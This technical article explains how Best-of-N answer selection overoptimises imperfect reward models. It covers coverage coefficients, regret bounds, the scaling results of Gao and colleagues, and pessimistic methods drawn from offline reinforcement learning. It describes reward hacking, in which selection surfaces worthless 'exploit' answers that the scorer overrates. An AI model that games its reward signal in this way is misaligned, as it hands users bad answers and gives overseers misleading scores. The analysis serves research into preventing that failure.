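# Pessimism in inference-time alignment: selecting answers when the base model covers good responses poorly

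## Choosing among sampled answers with an imperfect scorer

Inference-time alignment steers a language model's answers after training, without changing its weights. It uses extra computation on each prompt, typically to generate many candidate answers and pick one based on a second model's estimates of their quality. Those estimates tend to be least accurate for unusual answers, and searching for the highest estimate tends to turn up unusual answers. Pessimism is a family of methods that give a high score less weight when there is little evidence to support it.

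A language model takes a prompt x and produces a response y one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole responses, called a policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is the base model that supplies the candidate responses, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that it answers x with y.

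The true reward, r*(x, y), is the quality that people want from answer y to prompt x. For a school mathematics problem, it might be 1 if the final result is right and 0 otherwise. For a summary, it is a careful reader's judgment of its quality. Nobody can observe the true reward when choosing an answer, so the choice relies on a reward model, r̂(x, y), instead.

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to grade one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed labellers pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, asked which was better, and collected over 64,000 such judgements. They then took a language model, added an output layer that produces a single number, and adjusted it to minimise the average of

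−log σ( r̂(x, preferred) − r̂(x, rejected) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 corresponds to a coin flip, and a gap of 1 to a 73% chance that the human prefers the higher-scored summary. The labels are noisy even when a team takes care over them: labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

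Best-of-N, the simplest way to use such a scorer, draws N responses independently from π_ref, scores each with r̂, and returns the highest-scoring one. With N = 1, this is ordinary sampling.

Raising r̂ helps at first, since a decent scorer does separate better answers from worse ones. Past some point the score keeps rising while true reward falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, ran Best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to generate the answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by N = 512. Reinforcement learning can produce the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained this way against written grading criteria, and its score on a more trusted measure peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 the training score had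 climbed to 72%, while the trusted score had slipped below its peak.

### Why the scorer fails on rare answers

A reward model fits best on the kinds of answers that were common in its training data. Those answers come from language models much like the one it will later score, so most are typical and few are strange. If the reward model scores a typical answer wrongly, the mistake shows up as training error and gets corrected. The data barely constrain its scores for rare kinds of answers, so a surface feature that correlated with quality in the training set, such as a confident tone or a certain layout, can determine the score by itself.

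LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, found that a reward model's accuracy was more sensitive to unusual responses than to unusual prompts. In figures from a survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a reward model picked the better answer 72.3% of the time on familiar material, but only 65.69% of the time when experimenters replaced some words in the responses with random ones. Translating the prompts into other languages lowered its accuracy by only about two points.

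A loss of under seven points is an average over disturbed answers, so it can understate the harm to Best-of-N, which returns the answer with the highest score out of N. This rule favors answers that the scorer badly overrates over those it badly underrates. A few large overestimates can therefore do damage that barely changes an accuracy figure.

Stiennon and colleagues guarded against this in 2020. They retrained the summariser itself with reinforcement learning, and subtracted from the reward a penalty for departing from the original model. One of the penalty's two stated purposes was to keep the summaries from becoming too different from those the reward model was trained on.

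Not every scorer has this defect on every prompt. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) sampled about 20,000 answers to each problem and, for one GSM8K problem, plotted the scores of correct and incorrect answers separately. Under the best of their four reward models, no incorrect answer scored as high as the highest-scoring correct answer, so drawing more samples could only help on that problem.

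### Three answers, and three quantities

An example with made-up numbers is enough to define the quantities the theory uses. One prompt has three possible answers: an ordinary answer, which is mediocre, a good answer, and an exploit, which is worthless but has features that the reward model overrates.

| Answer | Probability under π_ref | True reward r* | Score r̂ | Probability × squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
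| Ordinary | 0.899 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Good | 0.100 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.001 |

*Regret* measures how far a selection method falls short. It needs a standard to fall short of, and the theory lets the analyst pick one: a comparator policy π*, meaning any good way of answering that one would like to match. Write J(π; x) for the expected true reward of a policy π on prompt x. If a method's answers follow the distribution π̂, its regret is

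J(π*; x) − J(π̂; x).

The comparator here always gives the good answer, so its expected reward is 0.8. A single draw from the base model has an expected reward of 0.899 × 0.4 + 0.100 × 0.8, or about 0.44, so its regret is about 0.36. A method that always returned the exploit would have a regret of 0.8. Expected reward is one of several ways to measure success. In the invited talk *When Best-of-N is Worse*, Block lists three things that govern how Best-of-N performs: coverage, the quality of the reward model, and the measure of success. Block argues that seemingly conflicting conclusions can all be correct under different measures.

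*Reward-model error* is the mean squared gap between score and true reward, on answers drawn from the reference policy:

ε_RM²(x) = E_{y ∼ π_ref} [ ( r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y) )² ].

In the example, the first two rows contribute nothing and the exploit contributes 0.001 × (1.0 − 0)², so ε_RM² is 0.001. The scorer is excellent by this measure because it is exactly right on 999 draws in 1,000. Its error on the exploit is the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 1, but the base model produces the exploit so rarely that the error barely affects the average. Huang and colleagues concede that mean squared error may not be the tightest way to describe a scorer's faults, and that bounds based on it may be conservative. They use it because it is common and standard training can reduce it.

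The *coverage coefficient* captures how far the base model is from the comparator. It is the average, over the comparator's answers, of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities:

C(π*) = E_{y ∼ π*} [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

If the comparator is the base model itself, every ratio is 1, so the coefficient is 1, the lowest possible value. "Always good" has a single ratio, 1 / 0.100, so its coefficient is 10. "Always exploit" has a coefficient of 1,000. Despite the name, a large coefficient means poor coverage, that is, the base model rarely produces what the comparator produces. The stricter uniform coverage coefficient takes the largest ratio over all answers, whereas C(π*) takes the average. The two are equal here because "always good" involves only one ratio, but in general the uniform coefficient can be much larger.

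### Long texts and tiny probabilities

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so any particular long answer is improbable. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Since real answers are long, one could object that good coverage is impossible and that no scorer could be reliable on anything.

Coverage should be measured against a comparator that spreads its probability over the many correct answers, rather than one that always returns the same string. Suppose that 10% of the base model's responses to a problem are correct, spread over an astronomical number of different wordings. A sensible comparator samples from the base model and discards the incorrect responses. Discarding the other 90% multiplies the probability of each correct response by ten, so the ratio π*/π_ref is 10 for all of them,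 and the coverage coefficient is also 10, regardless of their length. A comparator that always returned one particular correct response would earn no more reward, but its coefficient would be above 10⁶⁰.

The total probability that the base model gives to high-quality responses matters here. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this coverage in *The Coverage Principle*, and tested whether it holds up as responses get longer. They trained models on a graph-reasoning task and varied the required response length. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (an average log-ratio of probabilities), a standard measure of the distance between the model and its training data, grew in proportion to length. Their coverage measure, the share of responses that are at least N times likelier under the data than under the model, ended at about the same level for every length they tried.

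The same accounting applies to bad answers. A rule that uses only scores cannot distinguish two texts with the same score, so it makes sense to add their probabilities. Huang and colleagues do this in one of their proofs, sorting answers into bins by score and replacing each bin with a single answer that has the bin's total probability. Each row of the three-answer table is best read as such a bin. "Exploit, 0.001" means that one draw in 1,000 is a worthless text scored 1.0, whatever its wording. A low string probability is therefore weak evidence against an answer, since good answers have low string probabilities too.

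### A floor under every method

A fair comparison of selection methods must fix what information they may use and how their computation is measured. Huang and colleagues do this with the sample-and-evaluate framework. For a given prompt, a method may draw responses from π_ref, and it receives only each response's probability under π_ref and its score under r̂. Computation is measured by the number of samples N, which deliberately leaves out model size and hardware so that the count stays the same when the hardware changes. Best-of-N fits the framework and uses only the scores. Some methods use information the framework doesn't provide. For instance, the method of Yu and colleagues reads the reward model's internal activations.

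Inside this framework one can ask how well the best conceivable method could do with unlimited samples. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a regret below

¼ · √( C · ε_RM² ),

where C is the level of coverage that the comparator may have. More exactly: fix any base policy, any method, and any C from 16 up to the largest coefficient that the base policy allows. Then there exist a true reward, a reward model with error at most ε_RM², and a comparator with a coefficient of at most C, for which the method's regret is at least that large. With C = 100 and ε_RM² = 0.001, the floor is about 0.08. Cutting the scorer's mean squared error to a quarter halves it, and so does cutting the coefficient to a quarter.

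The square root arises because ε_RM² weights each squared error by the answer's probability, so an error of size δ on an answer of probability p adds only p × δ² to the total. If that answer accounts for all of ε_RM², its error is √(ε_RM² / p). The policy "always give that answer" has coverage C = 1/p, so this equals √(C · ε_RM²). In the three-answer example, ε_RM² = 0.001 would allow an error of at most 0.1 on the good answer and 1.0 on the exploit, and all of the example's error is on the exploit.

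The proof uses this to construct a bad case for any method. Huang and colleagues give every answer the same score, so the reward model carries no information, and look at the distribution π̂ of the method's outputs. They then choose the true reward based on π̂, raising it on answers the comparator gives more often than the method and lowering it on answers the method gives more often. They make the largest changes where π_ref is small and scale the changes to use up the permitted error. The resulting regret is ε_RM times the square root of the sum, over all answers, of (π* − π̂)² / π_ref.

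Two cases finish the argument. If the method strays far from the base model, so that its own coverage coefficient exceeds C/8, the comparator is the base model. The sum is then at least C/8 − 1, which is at least C/16 once C reaches 16, and the square root of 1/16 gives the factor of one quarter. If the method stays close to the base model, the comparator favours the answers the base model covers worst, and the sum is at least C/8. Either choice can be wrong, and the method cannot determine which one is wrong from what it observes.

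This is a worst-case result. The true reward in the proof is constructed to defeat one particular method, whereas real scorers' errors are not arranged that way. If those errors fall in recognisable places, a method that recognises them can do better than the floor on real prompts. The theorem also does not cover the three-answer example with "always good" as the comparator, since 10 is below 16, so the formula's value there, 0.025, gives only a sense of scale.

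The floor is still a useful target, because Huang and colleagues show that their chi-squared-regularised rule reaches it up to a constant factor. They also show that Best-of-N in general does not, even with the best choice of N. The same two quantities, C and ε_RM, appear in the bounds when a method may return k answers and only the best one counts. For that problem, *Best-of-Majority* gives a rule whose regret is of order √( C · ε_RM² / k ), plus a term for the scorer's error on the best answer, and a matching lower bound.

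## Best-of-N: why more samples can give a worse answer

In the three-answer example, Best-of-N returns the exploit whenever at least one of the N draws is the exploit, because nothing else scores 1.0. Otherwise it returns the good answer if it has drawn one, and an ordinary answer if it has not. All N draws miss the exploit with probability 0.999^N, and all N are ordinary with probability 0.899^N. The expected true reward is therefore

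0.8 · (0.999^N − 0.899^N) + 0.4 · 0.899^N = 0.8 · 0.999^N − 0.4 · 0.899^N.

| N | Chance of returning the exploit | Expected score | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.441 | 0.440 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.664 | 0.654 |
| 38 | 3.7% | 0.800 | 0.763 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.819 | 0.724 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.926 | 0.294 |

The good answer turns up about once in ten draws, so a few dozen draws almost always include it, and that accounts for the whole gain. Beyond the peak near N = 38, more draws do little except raise the chance of including the exploit, which turns up about once in a thousand draws. From about 600 draws onwards, Best-of-N does worse than a single draw from the base model, and its expected true reward tends to zero as N grows. The expected score keeps rising towards 1.0, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

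### Measuring the decline

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) reported an early case of this effect in school mathematics. It ranked sampled solutions with a verifier, a model that predicts whether a solution is correct. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then got worse. The paper suggests this happens because a long enough search finds incorrect solutions that the verifier ranks highly. Most of its experiments used 100 solutions. With 3,200 solutions, the best results came from letting roughly the top 30 vote on the final answer instead of using the highest-ranked one.

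Tracing the whole curve requires measuring true reward at every N, which is expensive if people do the measuring. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and defined its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then ran Best-of-N against each proxy, using answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, and recorded the gold score of the answer the proxy chose.

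They plotted the gold score against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between Best-of-N's output distribution and the base model. A standard formula gives this distance from N alone. Suppose that no two answers tie, and let u be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws its density is N · u^(N−1), which is also the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. Averaging the natural logarithm of that ratio over Best-of-N's answers gives

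KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The distance grows slowly: it is about 5.9 at N = 1,000 and about 10 at N = 60,000.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score over the base model followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · d).

The coefficient α sets how fast the gain grows at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The team chose this form from runs with N up to 1,000, then tested it on a run with N up to 60,000, where it predicted the results well. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and larger proxies had a smaller β. Switching to a 6-billion-parameter base model barely moved the distance at which the gold score peaked, so the decline depended mostly on the proxy.

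Gao and colleagues also considered why the curve turns down. If a score were the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, picking high scores would partly mean picking answers whose scores noise happened to raise. The winner's true reward would fall short of its score but still rise with it, so the noise would reduce the gain without reversing it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to a different kind of error, which occurs on answers unlike the proxy's training data, such as very long ones.

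The gold model limits what the experiment can establish. It shares an architecture with its proxies, and the experiment cannot detect where the gold model's scores differ from what people want. The paper acknowledges both problems.

### What the distance formula leaves out

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula is only an upper bound. Papers from Stiennon and colleagues (2020) onwards had treated it as exact. The 2024 paper's counterexample has two answers that are equally likely under the base model, one better than the other. At most, Best-of-N can raise the better answer's probability from one half to 1, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

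The gap comes from repeated draws of the same answer. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, so it is nearly exact when N²δ is small. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition because any particular text is so improbable. The condition may not hold for short answers, or for prompts where the base model nearly always gives the same reply. So the correction probably changes little in Gao and colleagues' curves, though it could shift the results for individual prompts.

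Even an exact KL divergence is a poor measure of exposure to the scorer's errors, because the logarithm compresses large departures on rare answers. In the three-answer example, raising N from 38 to 1,000 about doubles the true divergence of Best-of-N from the base model, from 2.2 to 4.6, but raises the coverage coefficient of Best-of-N's own output from about 10 to about 400. Gao and colleagues found a related problem when they trained a model by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty subtracted from the reward. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

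### More preference data, slowly

Better scorers postpone the decline, and collecting more comparisons is one way to improve a scorer. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores improve with more data but found no simple law for the improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran Best-of-N on 128 new prompts with N up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the largest gain in gold score across the values of N they tried.

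This peak gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. On this pattern, the gain rises very slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6. The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, but √(log M) fitted better for the larger proxies with clean labels.

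Aouad and colleagues support the pattern with a theoretical ceiling. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are suitable for any given prompt. No selection method at KL distance K from the base model can then gain more than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The largest of that many normal draws lies about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean. The comparisons provide no further information to guide optimisation beyond K ≈ log(pM). Since K is about log N for Best-of-N, the useful range of N depends on how much preference data was used to train the scorer.

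The argument explains why there is a limit to how much more samples can improve true reward, but not why they can reduce it. The scorer in this construction is the best possible estimate given the data, so the answers it chooses are, on average, as good as their scores. True reward can fall only if the scorer is wrong about the answers it ranks highest, so a theory that explains the fall has to include the scorer's error.

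### A bound with two opposing terms

Huang and colleagues supply such a theory, using the coverage coefficient C of a comparator policy and the reward-model error ε_RM². With rewards between 0 and 1, and N at least a constant times C · log(1/ε_RM), they prove that the regret of Best-of-N is at most a constant times

C · log(1/ε_RM) / N + √( N · ε_RM² ).

The search term, on the left, covers the risk that none of the N draws is as good as what the comparator would have given, and it falls as N grows. The ratio π*/π_ref is how many times as often the comparator gives an answer as the base model does, and its average over the comparator's answers is C. For any cut-off m, the comparator therefore gives answers with a ratio above m at most a fraction C/m of the time. Rejection sampling can imitate the rest by drawing from the base model and accepting each draw with probability proportional to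 the ratio, scaled so that the probability never exceeds 1. About one draw in m passes, so a pool of a few times m draws almost certainly contains an answer distributed like the comparator's. Best-of-N doesn't run this test, but its pool still contains that answer, and it returns one that scores at least as high.

With a perfect scorer, only the search problem remains. Chen and colleagues analyze this case using their coverage measure, here the share of the comparator's answers that are at least m times likelier under the comparator than under the base model. If that share is at most one half, and N is at least 2m · log(1/τ) for some small tolerance τ, the regret of Best-of-N is at most the share plus τ. More samples then only strengthen the guarantee.

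The error term, √(N · ε_RM²), rises with N. Best-of-N can return an answer only if one of its N draws produced it, so it returns any given answer at most N times as often as the base model does. Its own coverage coefficient is therefore at most N, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the scorer's average error on the answers Best-of-N returns is at most √(N · ε_RM²).

The loss comes closest to this limit when the overrated answers have a total probability of about 1/N. The scorer can then be wrong about them by √(N · ε_RM²) without exceeding its permitted average error, and N draws will include at least one of them about 63% of the time. In the three-answer example this happens at N = 1,000, where the error term is 1 and the loss in true reward is about 0.51. At N = 38 the error term is 0.19 but the actual loss is only 0.03, because 38 draws seldom include an answer with a probability of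 one in a thousand.

Other measures of scorer error give different bounds. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound that grows with the scorer's largest error on any answer, however rare that answer is. Huang and colleagues' bound uses mean squared error instead, so it can show that a small N is fairly safe.

### The price of the best N

The best guarantee comes from choosing N so that the two terms balance. Leaving out the logarithm, this means setting C/N equal to √N · ε_RM, which gives

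N = (C / ε_RM)^(2/3), and a regret of order C^(1/3) · ε_RM^(2/3).

The floor under every method is of order C^(1/2) · ε_RM. The Best-of-N guarantee differs in its exponent on ε_RM, which is 2/3 instead of 1 and makes the term larger because ε_RM is small. If training cuts a scorer's mean squared error a thousandfold, from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, the floor drops by a factor of about 32, while the Best-of-N guarantee improves only tenfold. Best-of-N benefits less from a better scorer because using the scorer fully requires a larger N, which amplifies the remaining error.

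Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which rules out closing the gap with a sharper proof. For every N there is a problem, with a comparator the base model covers well, on which Best-of-N has a regret of at least about ε_RM^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. With few samples, no method can learn enough about the prompt to compete with the comparator, and the regret is at least about 1/N. With many samples, the construction gives the scorer a serious error on low-probability answers, which Best-of-N then finds, and the regret is about √N · ε_RM. The two quantities both equal ε_RM^(2/3) at N = ε_RM^(−2/3), and at any other N one of them is larger.

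The problem in this theorem depends on N, so the theorem does not rule out a good choice of N for a problem that is already fully understood. It does rule out a recipe that computes N from C and ε_RM alone and always reaches the floor. Two prompts with the same coverage and scorer error can need different values of N, because the scorer's errors may fall on rarer answers for one prompt than for the other.

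### When a tuned N is nearly optimal

The gap closes when the uniform coverage coefficient, the largest value of π*/π_ref, is small. If this number, written C_∞, is finite, rejection sampling can imitate the comparator exactly, without setting any answers aside. Each draw passes the test with probability 1/C_∞, so all N draws fail with probability of about e^(−N/C_∞). For N of at least C_∞, Huang and colleagues bound the regret by a constant times

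e^(−N/C_∞) + √( N · ε_RM² ).

The search term now falls exponentially in N instead of as 1/N, so it becomes negligible when N is only a logarithmic factor above C_∞, before the error term has grown much. At N ≈ C_∞ · log(1/ε_RM), the regret is of order √( C_∞ · ε_RM² · log(1/ε_RM) ). Apart from the logarithm, this has the same form as the floor, with C_∞ in place of C. In the three-answer example, where "always good" has C_∞ = 10, this formula gives an N of about 35, close to the actual peak at 38. The agreement is partly luck, since the theorem determines N only up to a constant factor.

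C_∞ is no larger than C in the natural case where the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. A comparator that keeps only the base model's correct answers has the same probability ratio to the base model on all of them, so the largest ratio (C_∞) equals the average (C). A tuned Best-of-N is then already close to the best any method can guarantee. Huang and colleagues suspect this is why their pessimistic method often showed no clear advantage over Best-of-N on benchmarks that check only the final answer.

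With graded rewards, the two coefficients can differ greatly. Suppose a comparator gives one answer with probability 10⁻⁶ and the base model gives it with probability 10⁻¹¹. The ratio is 100,000, so C_∞ is at least that large, but the answer adds only 0.1 to the average ratio C. A comparator that reweights the base model's probabilities exponentially by reward can have a very large C_∞ and a modest C. Huang and colleagues use roughly this kind of construction in their lower bound. They expect a similar separation when graders check a whole proof as well as its conclusion, but have not tested this.

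Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, also argue that with today's long outputs, the largest ratio is unlikely to be small for any reasonable comparator unless rewards are right-or-wrong. They question whether expected reward is the right goal and prove that a tuned Best-of-N is optimal for win rate, the chance of beating a rival answer. They find that too large an N still leads to reward hacking even when the goal is win rate.

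### One setting for two jobs

Best-of-N has only one setting, N. It determines how widely the method searches, and keeping it small is the only safeguard against choosing answers the scorer has overrated. When good answers to a prompt are rare, Best-of-N needs a large N to find one, but a large N also makes it more likely to sample rare answers that the scorer overrates.

In a second made-up prompt, the exploit still appears once in 1,000 draws, but the base model produces the good answer once in 100 draws instead of once in ten. The best N rises from 38 to about 170, and the highest expected true reward that Best-of-N can reach falls from 0.763 to 0.614. No single N is best for both prompts. Using N = 38 for both gives an expected true reward of only 0.507 on the harder prompt, while using N = 170 for both lowers the reward on the easier one to 0.675.

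The best N also depends on how often the exploit turns up. On the original prompt, it is about 17 if the exploit turns up once in 100 draws and about 60 if it turns up once in 10,000, with the ordinary answer making up the difference in frequency. The selector cannot distinguish these cases, because it has only a score of 1.0 and no label showing whether the answer deserves it. Huang and colleagues raise the same objection to tuning N in practice, since the point at which more samples start to hurt may be impossible to know, especially for an individual prompt. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to estimate that point, but the method needs a set of answers whose true rewards are already known.

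Even with better tuning, the number of samples would still control both how widely Best-of-N searches and how well it avoids the exploit. On the harder prompt, the good answer is rare enough to justify about 170 draws, but those draws include the exploit about 16% of the time. When they do, Best-of-N returns it, because it picks the highest-scoring answer regardless of how rarely the base model produces an answer with that score.

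## Offline reinforcement learning: why uncertain estimates are marked down

Pessimistic selection takes its reasoning from offline reinforcement learning. An online learner finds out which actions earn reward by trying them, but an offline learner must choose a policy using only a fixed record of past actions and rewards. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives medicine and driving as examples, since experiments on patients or in traffic are costly and risky, while health records and driving logs are plentiful.

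Selecting an answer with a reward model is offline in the same sense. People compare the answers used to train the reward model before the selector receives its first prompt, and nobody grades the chosen answer in time to change the choice.

### One trial against a thousand

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Option A has averaged 0.6 over 1,000 trials, and option B earned 1.0 in its only trial. A greedy chooser takes B because its average is higher.

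The average of n independent trials typically differs from the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n. A cautious chooser therefore subtracts a margin of 1/√n from each average. This reduces A's average to 0.6 − 0.032 = 0.568 and B's to 1.0 − 1 = 0, so the cautious chooser takes A. The reduced figure is a lower confidence bound, a value that the true mean probably exceeds. With this margin, the true mean falls below the bound at most 14% of the time.

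*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a wider margin, √( log(2K/δ) / (2n) ), where K is the number of options and δ is the acceptable chance that any of the bounds fails. The paper sets δ to one over the total number of trials, which makes the margin about 2/√n here. Subtracting this margin lowers A's estimate to about 0.54 and B's to below zero.

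An optimistic chooser adds the margin instead, which gives A 0.632 and B 2.0, so it takes B. This is sensible for an online learner. If B's true mean is 0.3 and later trials match it, B's figure falls below A's by about the thirteenth trial. The learner loses less than 4 units of reward in total, and if B had been better than A, it would have found out. An offline learner who takes B loses 0.3 every time it uses the policy, and no new trial corrects the mistake. The penalty that Jin and colleagues subtract is the exploration bonus of online learning with its sign reversed.

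### How choosing the maximum creates bias

Each option's average payoff is an unbiased estimate of its true value, but the highest of several such averages tends to be too high. Rashidinejad and colleagues illustrate this with a best option that always pays 1/2 and other options that pay 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If ten of the poor options have been tried once each, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them paid 1 and so looks better than the best option. They prove that for any record of 500 or more trials, there is a problem on which choosing the option with the highest average loses nearly 0.3 in expectation, even though about nine in ten of the trials were of the best option.

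Jin and colleagues call the cause a spurious correlation: the choice and the errors in the estimates both depend on the same data. Write μ(a) for the true mean of option a, μ̂(a) for its estimate, a* for the best option and â for the chosen one. Because the greedy chooser picks the highest estimate, its loss satisfies

μ(a*) − μ(â) ≤ [ μ̂(â) − μ(â) ] + [ μ(a*) − μ̂(a*) ].

The bracket for a* averages to zero because the data don't affect which option is best. But â is often chosen because it was greatly overestimated, so its bracket does not average to zero.

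Now suppose the chooser subtracts a margin b(a) from each estimate, and every true mean lies within b(a) of its estimate. Then

μ(a*) − μ(â) ≤ μ(a*) − [ μ̂(â) − b(â) ] ≤ μ(a*) − [ μ̂(a*) − b(a*) ] ≤ 2 · b(a*).

The first inequality holds because the lower bound on â is valid, so replacing its true mean with that bound cannot reduce the difference. The next holds because â has the highest lower bound, and the last because the estimate for a* is off by at most b(a*). The chosen option's margin has dropped out, and the only margin left is that of a*.

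### Why only the good policy needs data

If A is the better option, the loss is at most 2 × 0.032, or about 0.06, however little anyone knows about B. If B is better, the formula gives a limit of 2, which is too large to guarantee anything. The data must therefore cover the good policy the chooser hopes to match, but they can be sparse everywhere else.

Jin and colleagues extend this to sequences of decisions, such as a course of treatment. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts a margin from the estimated value of each action at each step. The policy it learns falls short of the best policy by at most twice the sum of the margins along the best policy's path. Where rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps. The learned policy can also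 beat the policy that generated the data, because frequent records of a bad action do no harm as long as there are enough of the good one. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that, in certain settings, conservative updates can find approximately the best policy within the region the data cover.

Rashidinejad and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of C*, the largest ratio between how often the good policy takes an action and how often the data contain it. This is the uniform coverage coefficient with the dataset in place of the base model. With N records, the lower-confidence-bound rule has a loss of order √(C*/N), up to a logarithmic factor. Much of the earlier theory required a bound on this ratio for every policy, including bad ones.

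When the good option accounts for more than half of the records, so that C* is below 2, copying the most frequent choice does far better than the rule. With 100 records, two thirds of them of the good option, copying has an expected loss of at most 0.003, while √(C*/N) is 0.12. Copying fails completely once C* exceeds 2, and no single setting of the margin is optimal both above and below 2. The rule has this defect only in problems with a single context. With two or more contexts (prompts, for a language model), it is optimal up to logarithmic factors at every level of coverage, and C* need not be known in advance.

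*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) applies the argument to human preferences. It models the reward as a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer, and estimates the weights from comparisons by maximum likelihood, as standard reward-model training does. More comparisons improve the estimate, but only for combinations of features in which the compared answers differ. If both answers in every pair have the same length, the comparisons contain no information about the weight on length.

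Zhu and colleagues prove that, for some problems, always choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n above 1. A pessimistic version marks down answers that the comparisons represent poorly. Under a coverage assumption that the same problems satisfy, its loss is of order √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ) with probability at least 1 − δ, where d is the number of features. The theory assumes that the features stay fixed and training adjusts only the last layer of the reward model, but in practice the whole network can change. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that a penalty for moving away from the original model during policy training could supply the pessimism, though the choice of penalty matters a great deal.

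### From counts to the chi-squared divergence

A selector of sampled answers has no trial counts to work with, since it has probably never met the exact text before. The theory works from π_ref and ε_RM² instead, and the chi-squared divergence connects them. For a policy π, this divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y ∼ π_ref} [ ( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) − 1 )² ].

Expanding the square gives C(π) − 1, where C(π) is the coverage coefficient of π itself. The divergence is zero when π equals π_ref and grows with the square of the probability ratio.

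The expected error of the score under π can be rewritten as an average over the reference policy, weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities:

E_π [ r̂ − r* ] = E_{π_ref} [ (π / π_ref) · (r̂ − r*) ].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square values. The root mean square of the ratio is √C(π), and that of the error is ε_RM. Therefore

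E_π [ r̂ − r* ] ≤ √( 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref) ) · ε_RM.

Some papers define the divergence with a factor of one half, which puts a 2 in front of χ². The right-hand side is a margin of error for a whole policy, and subtracting it from the policy's expected score gives a lower bound on its true reward. Here is the calculation for policies that always return a single answer in the three-answer example, where ε_RM² is 0.001.

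| Policy | Expected score | C(π) | Margin | Lower bound | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ordinary | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| Always good | 0.8 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| Always exploit | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The exploit loses its whole score, just as option B did. The margins in the two cases have the same form. The margin for always returning an answer of probability p is ε_RM/√p. An option that makes up a share p of N trials has about pN trials, so its margin is 1/√(pN), which equals (1/√N)/√p, with 1/√N in place of ε_RM.

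The 1/√n margin covers chance error in independent trials, but a reward model's errors are often systematic, such as scoring confident prose too highly. The chi-squared margin covers both kinds of error because its derivation uses only the average squared error, whatever its source. However, a valid margin requires a value for ε_RM, which the selector can't measure without true rewards.

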